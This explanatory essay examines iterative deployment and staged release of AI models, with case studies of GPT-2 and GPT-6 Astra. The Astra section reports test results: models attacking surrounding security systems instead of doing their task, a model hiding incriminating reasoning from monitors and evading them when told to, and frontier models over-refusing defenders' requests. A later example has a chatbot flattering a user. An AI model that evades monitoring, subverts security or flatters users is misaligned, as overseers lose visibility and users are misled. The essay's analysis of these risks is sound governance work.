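# Public input and time to respond as a way of governing advanced AI

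## The idea and the argument for it

Iterative deployment means releasing a series of AI models to the public, each somewhat more capable than the last, and using what people learn from each release to make the next one safer. The name comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. A related practice, staged release, applies to a single model. The developer (the company or laboratory that trains the model) releases it in planned steps, by size, group of users or function, and looks for harm between steps. Both practices are based on the belief that outsiders will find problems the developer missed, and that a society copes better with a powerful technology when it arrives gradually.

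The belief matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time. Developers cannot list in advance everything such a model can do, or everything people will do with it. Laboratory tests reveal some of this, and defenders of iterative deployment think that much of the rest can be learned only from real people using the model.

### The loop and what it is for

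The mechanism is a loop in which a developer releases a system to some people, they report the problems they notice, and someone with authority over the system decides how to respond, either changing the next release or delaying it. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong doses for a common medicine. A pharmacist notices and writes to the developer, where a manager who can change the product judges the fault serious. The next version then refuses to give doses, or is held back until it gets them right. The fault will remain if the pharmacist doesn't report it, if her message reaches only someone who can't change the product, or if the next version is released before anyone reads the message.

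Developers do sometimes delay the next step. In August 2026 OpenAI told readers of its newsletter, *The Prompt*, that it had paused reinforcement learning (a training method that uses feedback to improve how a model behaves) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of such training remained on hold. But the company gave its own research into what future models might be able to do, particularly in cybersecurity, as the reason, and mentioned no user reports.

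People who defend this approach want three things from it, which they often fail to distinguish. They want developers to learn how their systems behave in other people's hands. They want society to have time to adjust, so that schools, hospitals, employers and legislatures can prepare before something more powerful arrives. And they want the public to have a say in what developers build and under what rules. A pharmacist who reports that a chatbot gave a wrong dose is giving feedback, which is information about the system. A citizen who thinks no chatbot should give doses at all, even correct ones, is offering public input, which is a view about what the system ought to be. A developer could collect a great deal of feedback without ever asking for public input, and it could also ask for public input before releasing anything.

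A release can serve one of these aims at the expense of the others. In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted access to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Such a restriction gives people more time to respond because it delays general access to the model. But the developer learns less because fewer users can find faults, and the restriction doesn't give the public a say.

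### OpenAI's case

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) includes all three aims. It describes how the company meant to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI's case for information was that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". It proposed instead a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". If developers deployed weaker versions first, they would face fewer situations in which they had only one chance to get things right.

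That reasoning depends on an assumption about how AI progresses, which OpenAI spelled out two years later. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasts two views. If AGI arrives as a sudden jump, we can learn little about it from today's systems, and it makes sense to treat them with more caution than their apparent power warrants, as OpenAI did when it first held back GPT-2 in 2019. If AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, the best available way to learn about the next system is to study the current one. OpenAI said that it had moved from the first view to the second. It likened the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test for people in the field. Those who expected a jump saw a setback for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn. Much of the disagreement over iterative deployment is therefore about whether progress will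 be sudden or gradual, and someone who expects a jump can accept everything OpenAI learned from ChatGPT and still object to the approach.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. But it also thought that an AGI able to speed up its own development might bring major changes surprisingly fast, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably move quickly in its final stages. It therefore said that developers might need to slow down together at critical points to give society enough time, even if they had no technical need to.

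The 2023 text also argued that gradual release would give the public a say by letting people collectively "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low", and it called for public consultation on major decisions. OpenAI has since separated this aim from deployment. In 2025 it gave three purposes for iterative deployment: to understand safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. The last of these replaced the earlier aim of letting the public work out what it wants. OpenAI still sought public input, and in the same statement it invited comment on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. But it treated such input as a separate activity rather than a result of release. In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, kept the two separate, placing democratic decisions about AI under the principle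 of "democratization" and iterative deployment under "resilience".

The resilience principle is the current form of the argument. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called it "an expansion of our long-held strategy of iterative deployment". He wrote that society needs time to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of capability. He gave two examples. If a model makes it easier to create a new pathogen, society needs defences that work against any pathogen. As models get better at hacking, defenders should quickly use them to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. In both examples, people outside the company do most of the work, and the developer's own learning plays a smaller role than in earlier forms of the argument.

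OpenAI had prepared this shift a few months earlier in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which takes the internet as its model. The paper says that a whole field of cybersecurity grew up to protect the internet, with software, encryption, standards and emergency response teams, and that this field, rather than any single policy or company, reduced the risk to a level society could live with. OpenAI wanted something similar for AI, whether the technology spreads at an ordinary pace or at one "humanity has not seen before". People on OpenAI's side admit that the analogy is weaker when it comes to speed. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, written for the OpenAI Foundation, Zaremba estimated that societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, but would have only years to do so with AI.

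Who makes the decisions in the loop has also changed. In 2023 OpenAI mostly made its own decisions about deployment, although it favoured independent audits before release and thought that major governments should have insight into large training runs. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) supported state laws that require public reporting of safety incidents, and it listed incident reporting among the more ambitious ideas that policymakers should begin to consider. By September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was asking Congress for mandatory national requirements with clear incident-reporting rules, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for frontier risks, and he wanted democratically accountable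 standards to replace that arrangement. He also borrowed his colleague Greg Brockman's phrase "defenders window" for the limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders strengthen critical systems before powerful offensive tools become widespread. Lehane thought that policymakers' time to act was also running out.

OpenAI has attached conditions to the strategy from the start. In 2023 it said that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefit and harm shifted, for instance if deployment was empowering malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race. In 2025 it added that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it might limit a risky model to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed, not the model itself. In Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), Altman told Stanford students that as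 models improved, major updates every couple of years would have to give way to smaller, more frequent ones, and that it was "not super obvious" yet how to do this. Altman wrote in his 2026 principles that, besides relying on iterative deployment and resilience, the company also has to make the systems themselves safe.

OpenAI has a commercial reason to favor this idea. In the newsletter that reported the training pause, it also described broad access as the base of its business. By its account, access brings scale, which brings the revenue that pays for the next model's computing power. This interest doesn't make the argument stronger or weaker, but it is a reason to test the premises independently of OpenAI.

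### The Collingridge dilemma

The complaint about planning in a vacuum has a longer history. David Collingridge gave the problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). According to Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), Collingridge began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's unwanted effects. Somebody must know about the harm, whether it has already begun or is still to come, and people must still be able to change the technology enough to prevent it.

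The two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Collingridge's summary of the problem, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". His example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and how they used it, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. By the time these effects were clear, change had become slow and expensive.

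Technologies get harder to change for at least two reasons. They come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many. The second reason is political. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, groups with an interest in a technology's continued use gather around it and obstruct efforts to control it.

Collingridge had no faith in better forecasting. He held that people who make decisions about a new technology cannot even list the possible outcomes, so they cannot weigh one risk against another. They can, however, keep their decisions "corrigible", or easy to correct. A decision is corrigible if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, if the mistake does little harm, and if they can soon put it right. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that it helps to keep several technical options open and to build systems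 out of many small units, because a few very large ones tie their owners to expensive and specialised infrastructure.

Staged exposure could offer a way out of the dilemma. If each release is modest and there is enough time before the next, a system's effects can appear while few people depend on it. The developer then learns things it could not have forecast, while the technology can still be changed.

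Croy's main objection to Collingridge is that corrigibility takes money and time, and in the early days of a technology nobody knows how much of it is worth having. People who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. Croy concluded that Collingridge's advice is useless without some ability to predict, but that fortunately people can foresee something about most technologies before it is too late to act. Where they can foresee a serious danger, the forecast itself justifies going slowly. Similarly, an AI developer deciding how small the next release should be needs some estimate of how badly it could go wrong, and releasing in steps does not provide that estimate before the step is taken.

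Genus and Stirling have a different complaint. They found that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of Collingridge's thought. He cared about who controls technology, and he wanted people whom decision-makers usually exclude to gain influence over its direction at the expense of established interests. A developer that monitors its own products and corrects its own mistakes would meet only part of that demand. On this reading, Collingridge wanted technology to be controllable in large part so that the public could have a say in it.

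### The argument in five premises

OpenAI's statements do not lay out their case premise by premise. Put in that form, it runs as follows.

1. Each release is a small enough step that people can undo its harms.
2. Serious faults show in public use.
3. Reports of those faults reach someone able to act.
4. That person or body acts before the next step.
5. What people learn from one system applies to the next.

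Therefore advanced AI is safer if it reaches the public in steps.

Premise 1 holds even if releases do some harm, as long as people can repair it. This is the best way to understand OpenAI's talk of relatively low stakes. Premise 2 is about where faults become visible. OpenAI stated it positively in 2025, when it wrote that iterative deployment helps it understand threats from real-world use.

Premise 3 requires a channel for public input and someone to receive it, such as an engineer at the developer, a regulator, or an independent body that collects reports from many companies. Under premise 4, how fast a response must be depends on the release schedule. A six-month response is quick if the next model is a year away but too late if it is six weeks away. Premise 5 applies the continuous view of AI progress to safety lessons.

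Each of the three aims depends on a different set of these premises. Getting information that makes the next model safer requires all five. Giving society time to respond depends mostly on premises 1 and 4, and for this aim the bodies that must act under premise 4 include schools, hospitals and legislatures as well as the developer. Giving the public a say requires versions of premises 3 and 4 that concern opinions instead of fault reports. The opinions have to reach someone with power over the system, and that person has to act on them while the choice is still open. This aim does not require premise 2, because people can object to a system that works exactly as its developer intended.

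## Releasing a system in stages

The argument's first premise is that each release is a small enough step for people to undo its harms. Releasing a finished AI model is not inherently a small step, so the developer has to divide the release into stages. The time between stages is meant for monitoring malicious users and studying possible harms, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), but it has no standard length. Substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

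### Ways to divide a release

One way to stage a release is by model size. Developers often build the same design in several sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger versions are usually more capable. If the developer releases the smallest first, outsiders can study a weaker version of the model being held back. What they learn is useful only if the small model's faults resemble the large one's. Meanwhile, researchers with good uses for the large model can't use it.

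Staging by group releases the same model to one group after another. Employees might use it first, then selected organisations, then paying customers. The developer can learn about the actual model this way, even from use inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

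The weakness of this method is that early users differ from later ones. Security engineers won't use a chatbot the way a lonely teenager or a fraudster would. Early testers also depend on the developer's goodwill for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Such a board could admit users with a wider range of uses, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing access for publishing unflattering results.

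With staging by function, many people get the model, but it refuses certain tasks or lacks certain tools. For example, it might check a program for security flaws but refuse to write code that exploits them. People get the useful functions early, and the developer sees how they try to get around the restrictions. But the most dangerous function gets the least outside testing, and legitimate users lose it too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that frontier models were refusing many requests from people who defend computer systems.

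Releases also differ in whether the developer can take them back. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can change it, restrict it or switch it off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the file that holds its parameters), anyone can copy them, so the developer can't recall them. Hosting a model before publishing its weights gives the developer time to change its mind, although outsiders can't examine the model as closely. A leak can cut that time short. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

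Even the release of a hosted model is only partly reversible. Switching the model off doesn't undo what people have already done with it, and users come to depend on it. OpenAI's sudden withdrawal of GPT-4o in 2025 upset many users (Infobae, *Sam Altman se disculpó por el lanzamiento "caótico" de GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-documented staged release is that of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It held back the full model, the training data and the training code, and published the smallest version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). OpenAI promised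 to discuss the strategy again in six months but did not announce a series of further releases. It presented staged release as its method in May, when it made the second release.

| 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
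| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months, and a template agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, and a better detector |

Each step put weights into the public's hands, so OpenAI could slow the sequence or stop it but could not reverse it.

Meanwhile, four institutions studied the models, including the one not yet released to the public. Cornell University looked at how readily people believe disinformation written by a language model. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies explored how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on specialised material).

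The Cornell work bore most directly on the question of model size. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes two studies by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain. In the first, the researchers had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article and picked the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger models' stories credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article. The second study used stories that had not been picked by hand, as a spammer probably would, and asked readers about clarity, accuracy and believability. OpenAI reported credibility scores, on a ten-point scale, of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. Moving to the full model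 added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the previous increase in size, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model. Many readers noticed mistakes in the stories but explained them away.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models wrote propaganda consistent with each ideology. An existing detector missed most of it but almost never flagged human-written text, so even a few flagged texts from one source would be grounds for suspicion.

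OpenAI's own detector was about 95% accurate on text from the full model. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. This gap greatly affects the number of false positives. If a language model wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website, a detector that is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of text would catch 95 of them but also flag 495 human posts, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about ten human posts. OpenAI accepted that its detector wasn't good enough to use alone.

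A small model can also be a poor guide to how hard it is to detect a large model's text. A simple detector correctly identified 88% of texts for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest, and detectors trained on small models' output did worse on larger models' output. Someone who had only the February model would have underestimated how hard detection would become. The samples that OpenAI published in May partly solved this problem by letting outsiders study the large model's writing before they could run the model.

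OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. People there had discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found a few explicit plans but nobody writing the code to carry them out. In November it concluded that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far".

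The strength of that finding depends on how likely OpenAI was to detect misuse if there was any. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, and that states and sophisticated criminal groups are hard to observe. Finding no misuse was therefore good evidence that amateurs weren't misusing the model, but only weak evidence that professionals weren't. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a capable group is misusing the model. If monitoring had a 90% chance of exposing such a group, finding nothing would lower the estimate to about 4%. If monitoring had only a 10% chance, the estimate would fall to about 28%.

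### Could a finding have stopped the next step?

When OpenAI released the larger 774-million model in August, it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of that model, could change its plan to release the full one. But it did not name a credibility score, a detection rate or a level of misuse that would do so, and it went ahead after several unwelcome results. In the August announcement, OpenAI reported that readers found GPT-2's samples almost as convincing as real journalism, and said that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". By November it also knew that extremists could adapt GPT-2 and that its own detector fell short of what it thought necessary.

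The Cornell scores are the finding most likely to have affected OpenAI's decision. If credibility had risen sharply between the two largest models, OpenAI would have lost one of its main reasons for releasing the largest one. Clear evidence of serious misuse might also have delayed the release, since Solaiman and colleagues wrote that such evidence would affect the timing of release decisions.

By November, though, a delay would have achieved little. Withholding the model had become less effective while OpenAI was collecting the evidence, because others had released larger language models since August. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, since motivated people could reproduce the model whatever OpenAI did. OpenAI said that it was continuing with its original plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

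### Why one developer can't stage a release alone

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane argues that staged release depends on coordination, because a developer can control when its own model comes out but not when an equivalent appears. For the thesis, he carried out 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021.

Reproducing other people's work is a normal part of science, and AI researchers expect one another to publish their methods and software so that others can check and build on them. Researchers who publish a paper have no right to stop anyone from using its ideas. Shevlane calls this arrangement a "knowledge-control regime", a term he takes from the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner for the rules and customs that determine who may have, use and share knowledge. In AI, the regime exists to help scientists evaluate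 results. As a side effect, powerful software gets what Shevlane calls "diplomatic immunity", because people treat it as scientific knowledge and not as a possibly hazardous machine. OpenAI was asking researchers to make an exception to a practice most of them thought was good.

Shevlane describes an undergraduate who reproduced GPT-2 and an offer of free computing power for people who wanted to do the same. Solaiman and colleagues mention two student projects. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but decided not to after talking to other researchers, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2.

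The delay ends as soon as the most willing group publishes the model, so it is less likely to hold when more groups are able to publish. If five groups can publish, and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten groups, it is about 11%.

Persuasion can improve those odds, as it did with Leahy. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also staged their own releases. OpenAI called coordination "difficult, but possible". It had to talk candidly with other organisations about unreleased systems, and often didn't know whom to approach. Shevlane found that efforts to change how researchers share their work progressed slowly overall and met resistance from the research community and its institutions.

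OpenAI offered access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through a hosted platform instead of publishing its weights. Shevlane examines this as a different form of control, and also describes scale as a strategy, with a "compute moat" around models that take a lot of computing power to build. Students can't build such models, but another company with as much computing power can, and if it releases one first, a staged release loses much of its protective effect.

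### The burden of proof

In 2025, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as caution suited to a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, objected publicly. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Brundage praised most of OpenAI's text but said the GPT-2 release had been "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step, and he said none of this had depended on expecting a jump.

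The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The reasons they give concern people misusing a text generator, and they don't mention AGI arriving suddenly. They also partly support OpenAI's later account, because OpenAI was being cautious partly for practice. In February 2019 it wrote that it was not sure the decision was right for GPT-2, but that the field would eventually have to settle how to publish risky research. However, a developer who expects steady progress rather than a sudden jump also has reason to practise while mistakes do little harm.

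Many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected its caution was a publicity stunt. If a developer warns about a model that turns out to be harmless, fewer people may listen to its next warning.

Brundage was more worried about the future. He thought the new text was setting up a burden of proof under which people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act on a concern, and that otherwise the company would "just keep shipping". OpenAI had written that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, and it had not stated the burden of proof Brundage described. But it also had not said how much evidence of danger should delay a release, or how much evidence of safety should permit one.

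A developer could widen access unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, or it could hold back until it has shown that the model is safe. GPT-2 easily passes under the first rule but doesn't clearly pass under the second, because OpenAI could not see what the most capable misusers were doing. Which rule makes sense depends on the stakes. If *p* is the probability that widening access causes a serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm and *B* is the benefit of widening now instead of later, then widening is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is less than *B*, or when *p* is less than *B* / *H*. If the possible harm is a thousand times greater and the benefit is the same, the acceptable probability is a thousand times smaller. A search that found no misuse might therefore be enough for a spam generator but far from enough for a model that could help to shut down a power grid.

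MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, applies this reasoning to human extinction in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that people who wait for visible effects from an exponentially improving technology will always respond too late. He fears that developers will remember only that OpenAI looked silly over GPT-2.

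OpenAI's best answer is that requiring complete proof before release would prevent the real use that might provide it. Releasing in stages can avoid this problem, because a release to a hundred people needs less proof than a release to a hundred million. But this works only if each expansion has to pass its own test. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment also works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little.

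### GPT-6 Astra in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards they require. Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find flaws of every severity that are unknown to the makers of many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

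On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason to pause, the opposite of the rule Brundage had feared.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the company's decision on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. OpenAI therefore classed Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. Its framework now required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and OpenAI itself judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. It reported that Astra had refused 91.5% of forbidden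 cyber requests in tests with prompts designed to defeat its training, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, where models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

OpenAI's own staff were the first to use GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests before internal use and then went through a restricted period before more employees could use it to write code. OpenAI said this experience shaped the safeguards for the public release.

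The public stages went much faster. On 3 September Astra went to organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems. A day later it was reaching Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro plans, according to Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). By 5 September Altman had announced access for Plus subscribers, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *奥尔特曼致歉"GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱"* (2026). They could use Astra in OpenAI's tools for work and coding but not in ordinary chat. People on the Free and Go plans had no access, according to Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*. Outside developers had access by the following week.

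Two days may be long enough to notice overloaded servers or a safeguard that blocks ordinary work, but it is far too short for the research that staged release is supposed to allow. OpenAI had also promised the wider release in "the coming days" before the first customers had used the model, and *Path to Astra* did not name any finding from them that would delay it. The Preparedness Framework governed whether Astra could be released at all, but the order in which customers received it looks more like a delivery schedule than a series of tests.

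The quickest public feedback in this case was about the delay itself. Users pushed for an even shorter one, and Pro subscribers, who usually get new models early, complained about having to wait. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reported that Altman apologised for a "messy" launch. As compensation, OpenAI offered paying users an extra reset of their usage limits for each day without access.

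OpenAI was slower to release the dangerous functions. The public version of Astra would help review code and apply patches, but Infobae reported that it refused to write proof-of-concept attacks, which show that a flaw can be exploited. A small group of testers got access to the advanced cybersecurity functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, the programme's tier for approved defenders. A second tier, Daybreak Red, already gave its members GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for testing attacks and more advanced research on security flaws. OpenAI said who would get access next but did not publish the results that would allow the expansion.

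One safeguard had become less reliable. OpenAI monitors the reasoning its models write out as they work, and on launch day its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that these were adversarial tests and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break security rules. Six days after launch, when Astra had already reached most paying subscribers, OpenAI revised the system card to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to OpenAI's search of forums in 2019.

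OpenAI took the next step on 5 November, when it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws and developing fixes. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reported that a limited number of customers in the Red tier would get it first, under stricter identity checks and closer monitoring. OpenAI officials said the model had already found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, which the browser's makers had since patched. Some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers could use models with published weights and strip out the safeguards. As with GPT-2, OpenAI could restrict access to its own model but had no control over models other developers had released.

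## What users and outside researchers notice, and what it costs them

A serious fault can appear in public use, as iterative deployment requires, without anyone recognising it. Suppose a man tells a chatbot his side of a quarrel with his wife, and it replies that she is a narcissist and he should leave her. He is relieved and gives the answer a thumbs-up, so the developer records the conversation as a success and learns nothing from the fault.

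### Four channels

Developers learn about a released system through ratings and usage data, complaints, deliberate probing by outsiders, and studies of the system's effects on people.

The developer controls ratings and usage data almost completely. It decides whether an answer has a feedback button, what the button asks and who reads the results. It can also run an A/B test, giving a small group of users a new version while everyone else keeps the old one, to compare how the two groups rate and use the system. This data takes little time or money to collect and covers an enormous number of conversations. But a rating records only whether somebody liked an answer when they read it. A user who doesn't know that an answer is wrong has no reason to mark it down, and someone who is gradually losing trust in their own judgement may still be pleased with every conversation.

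Users decide what to complain about and where. They can write to the developer, post on social media, talk to a journalist or use a reporting system run by a public body. A complaint can describe a fault that nobody at the developer had thought to ask about, and a public complaint is hard to ignore. But complaining takes effort, and users have to recognise a fault and mind it before they will report it. Complaints therefore tend to miss harms that people enjoy, find embarrassing or don't connect with the system.

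Probing, often called red-teaming, means trying to make a system misbehave. Academics, security professionals and amateurs who enjoy getting chatbots to break their rules all do it. They choose what to look for, but the developer controls their access to a hosted model. In the United States, people who test models without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. Probing can show that a system is able to do something harmful. It is much less useful for finding out how often this happens to ordinary users, and a few hours of it won't show how a year of friendly conversation affects someone.

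Studies of how AI models affect people are the best way to find harms that develop slowly. Researchers can follow users over time, compare them with non-users or analyse large numbers of conversations. But these studies take so long that the developer may have replaced the model before the results come out. The developer also usually holds the conversation records that researchers need.

People who don't use the system are hard to see through any of these channels. The wife in the example has no thumbs-down button. She may not know that a chatbot was involved, in which case she can't complain about it. A study that recruited only chatbot users would also miss her.

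### The public as testers

In August 2023, members of the public tried to make leading developers' language models fail at DEF CON, a large computer-security conference. The White House had announced that the developers would take part. Adversarial Nibbler, a competition that began in July 2023, collected prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. An event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, in February 2024 combined testing with discussion of how Black residents might use AI in their lives.

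These events serve two purposes that can conflict. Developers want examples they can turn into tests, training data or rules. They need participants who find many faults, so a contest with prizes is a sensible way to collect this feedback. Other organisers want participants to work out for themselves what counts as harm and to argue about who should control the technology, which begins to produce public input. These discussions take time and some teaching, and they may produce nothing an engineer can use.

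In the 1920s, the journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could know enough to judge the many complicated questions a modern state faces. The philosopher John Dewey agreed that inquiry needs experts, but thought they would serve the interests of a few unless the public could tell them what it needed. Finding faults in AI systems is a fairly easy case for Dewey's side, because a nurse can notice that a language model's advice would endanger her patients without understanding how the model works.

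Outside testers also have to decide when to publish. If they describe a dangerous flaw immediately, other people can exploit it. Security researchers often tell the system's owner first and allow time for a repair. This protects users only if the owner makes the repair, so testers need some way to go public if the owner doesn't.

### What feedback forms collect

For most people, the feedback button is the only channel in front of them. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, October 2026), a collaboration between academic researchers and the online marketplace eBay, examines how well it works. The researchers first inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. They then asked 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and legal specialists, to judge the feedback tools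 of 12 products, three per person, against 11 criteria, such as how easy the tool was to find. Finally, they built a prototype and watched 13 American eBay users try to report an imaginary problem with it, for example a biased or offensive answer.

Participants readily used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to report an unhelpful answer. When the imagined problem was more serious, some looked instead for a "report" option or customer support, because they saw the thumbs as a vote. The feedback forms in existing products all had categories for ordinary quality problems such as irrelevance, but only some had categories for harm, bias or offensive content, and some hid these in a second menu or a separate process.

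Participants mostly understood "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous, so they might not have used it to report harassment. They also doubted they could tell whether something broke privacy or copyright law. Most of the products the team examined didn't explain what would happen to the feedback or who would see it, and some participants doubted that anyone would read it.

Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, adding six to eight plainly worded categories and a large text box, and giving users a separate way to report serious problems. They also advise companies to keep the categories for harm and bias even if people rarely choose them.

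A test with thirteen people can show that a form is confusing, but it is far too small to estimate how many users the form confuses. All thirteen were eBay customers responding to invented problems. eBay funded the work, employed two of the four authors and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, although the academic researchers ran and analysed the user tests. The study also follows users only until they press "send", so it doesn't measure whether a company then fixes anything.

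### Faults too rare for a test

The best argument for learning from public use is arithmetical. Suppose that a fault occurs once in a million conversations, and that a developer tests 10,000 conversations before release. The chance that the fault appears at least once in the test is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. In the spring of 2025 some 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had only one conversation a week, the same fault would appear about 500 times a week.

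A test with no failures does rule out some failure rates. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this result, which statisticians call the rule of three, 3/*n* is an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a developer handling 500 million conversations a week could still have as many as 150,000 failures a week. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million conversations without a failure.

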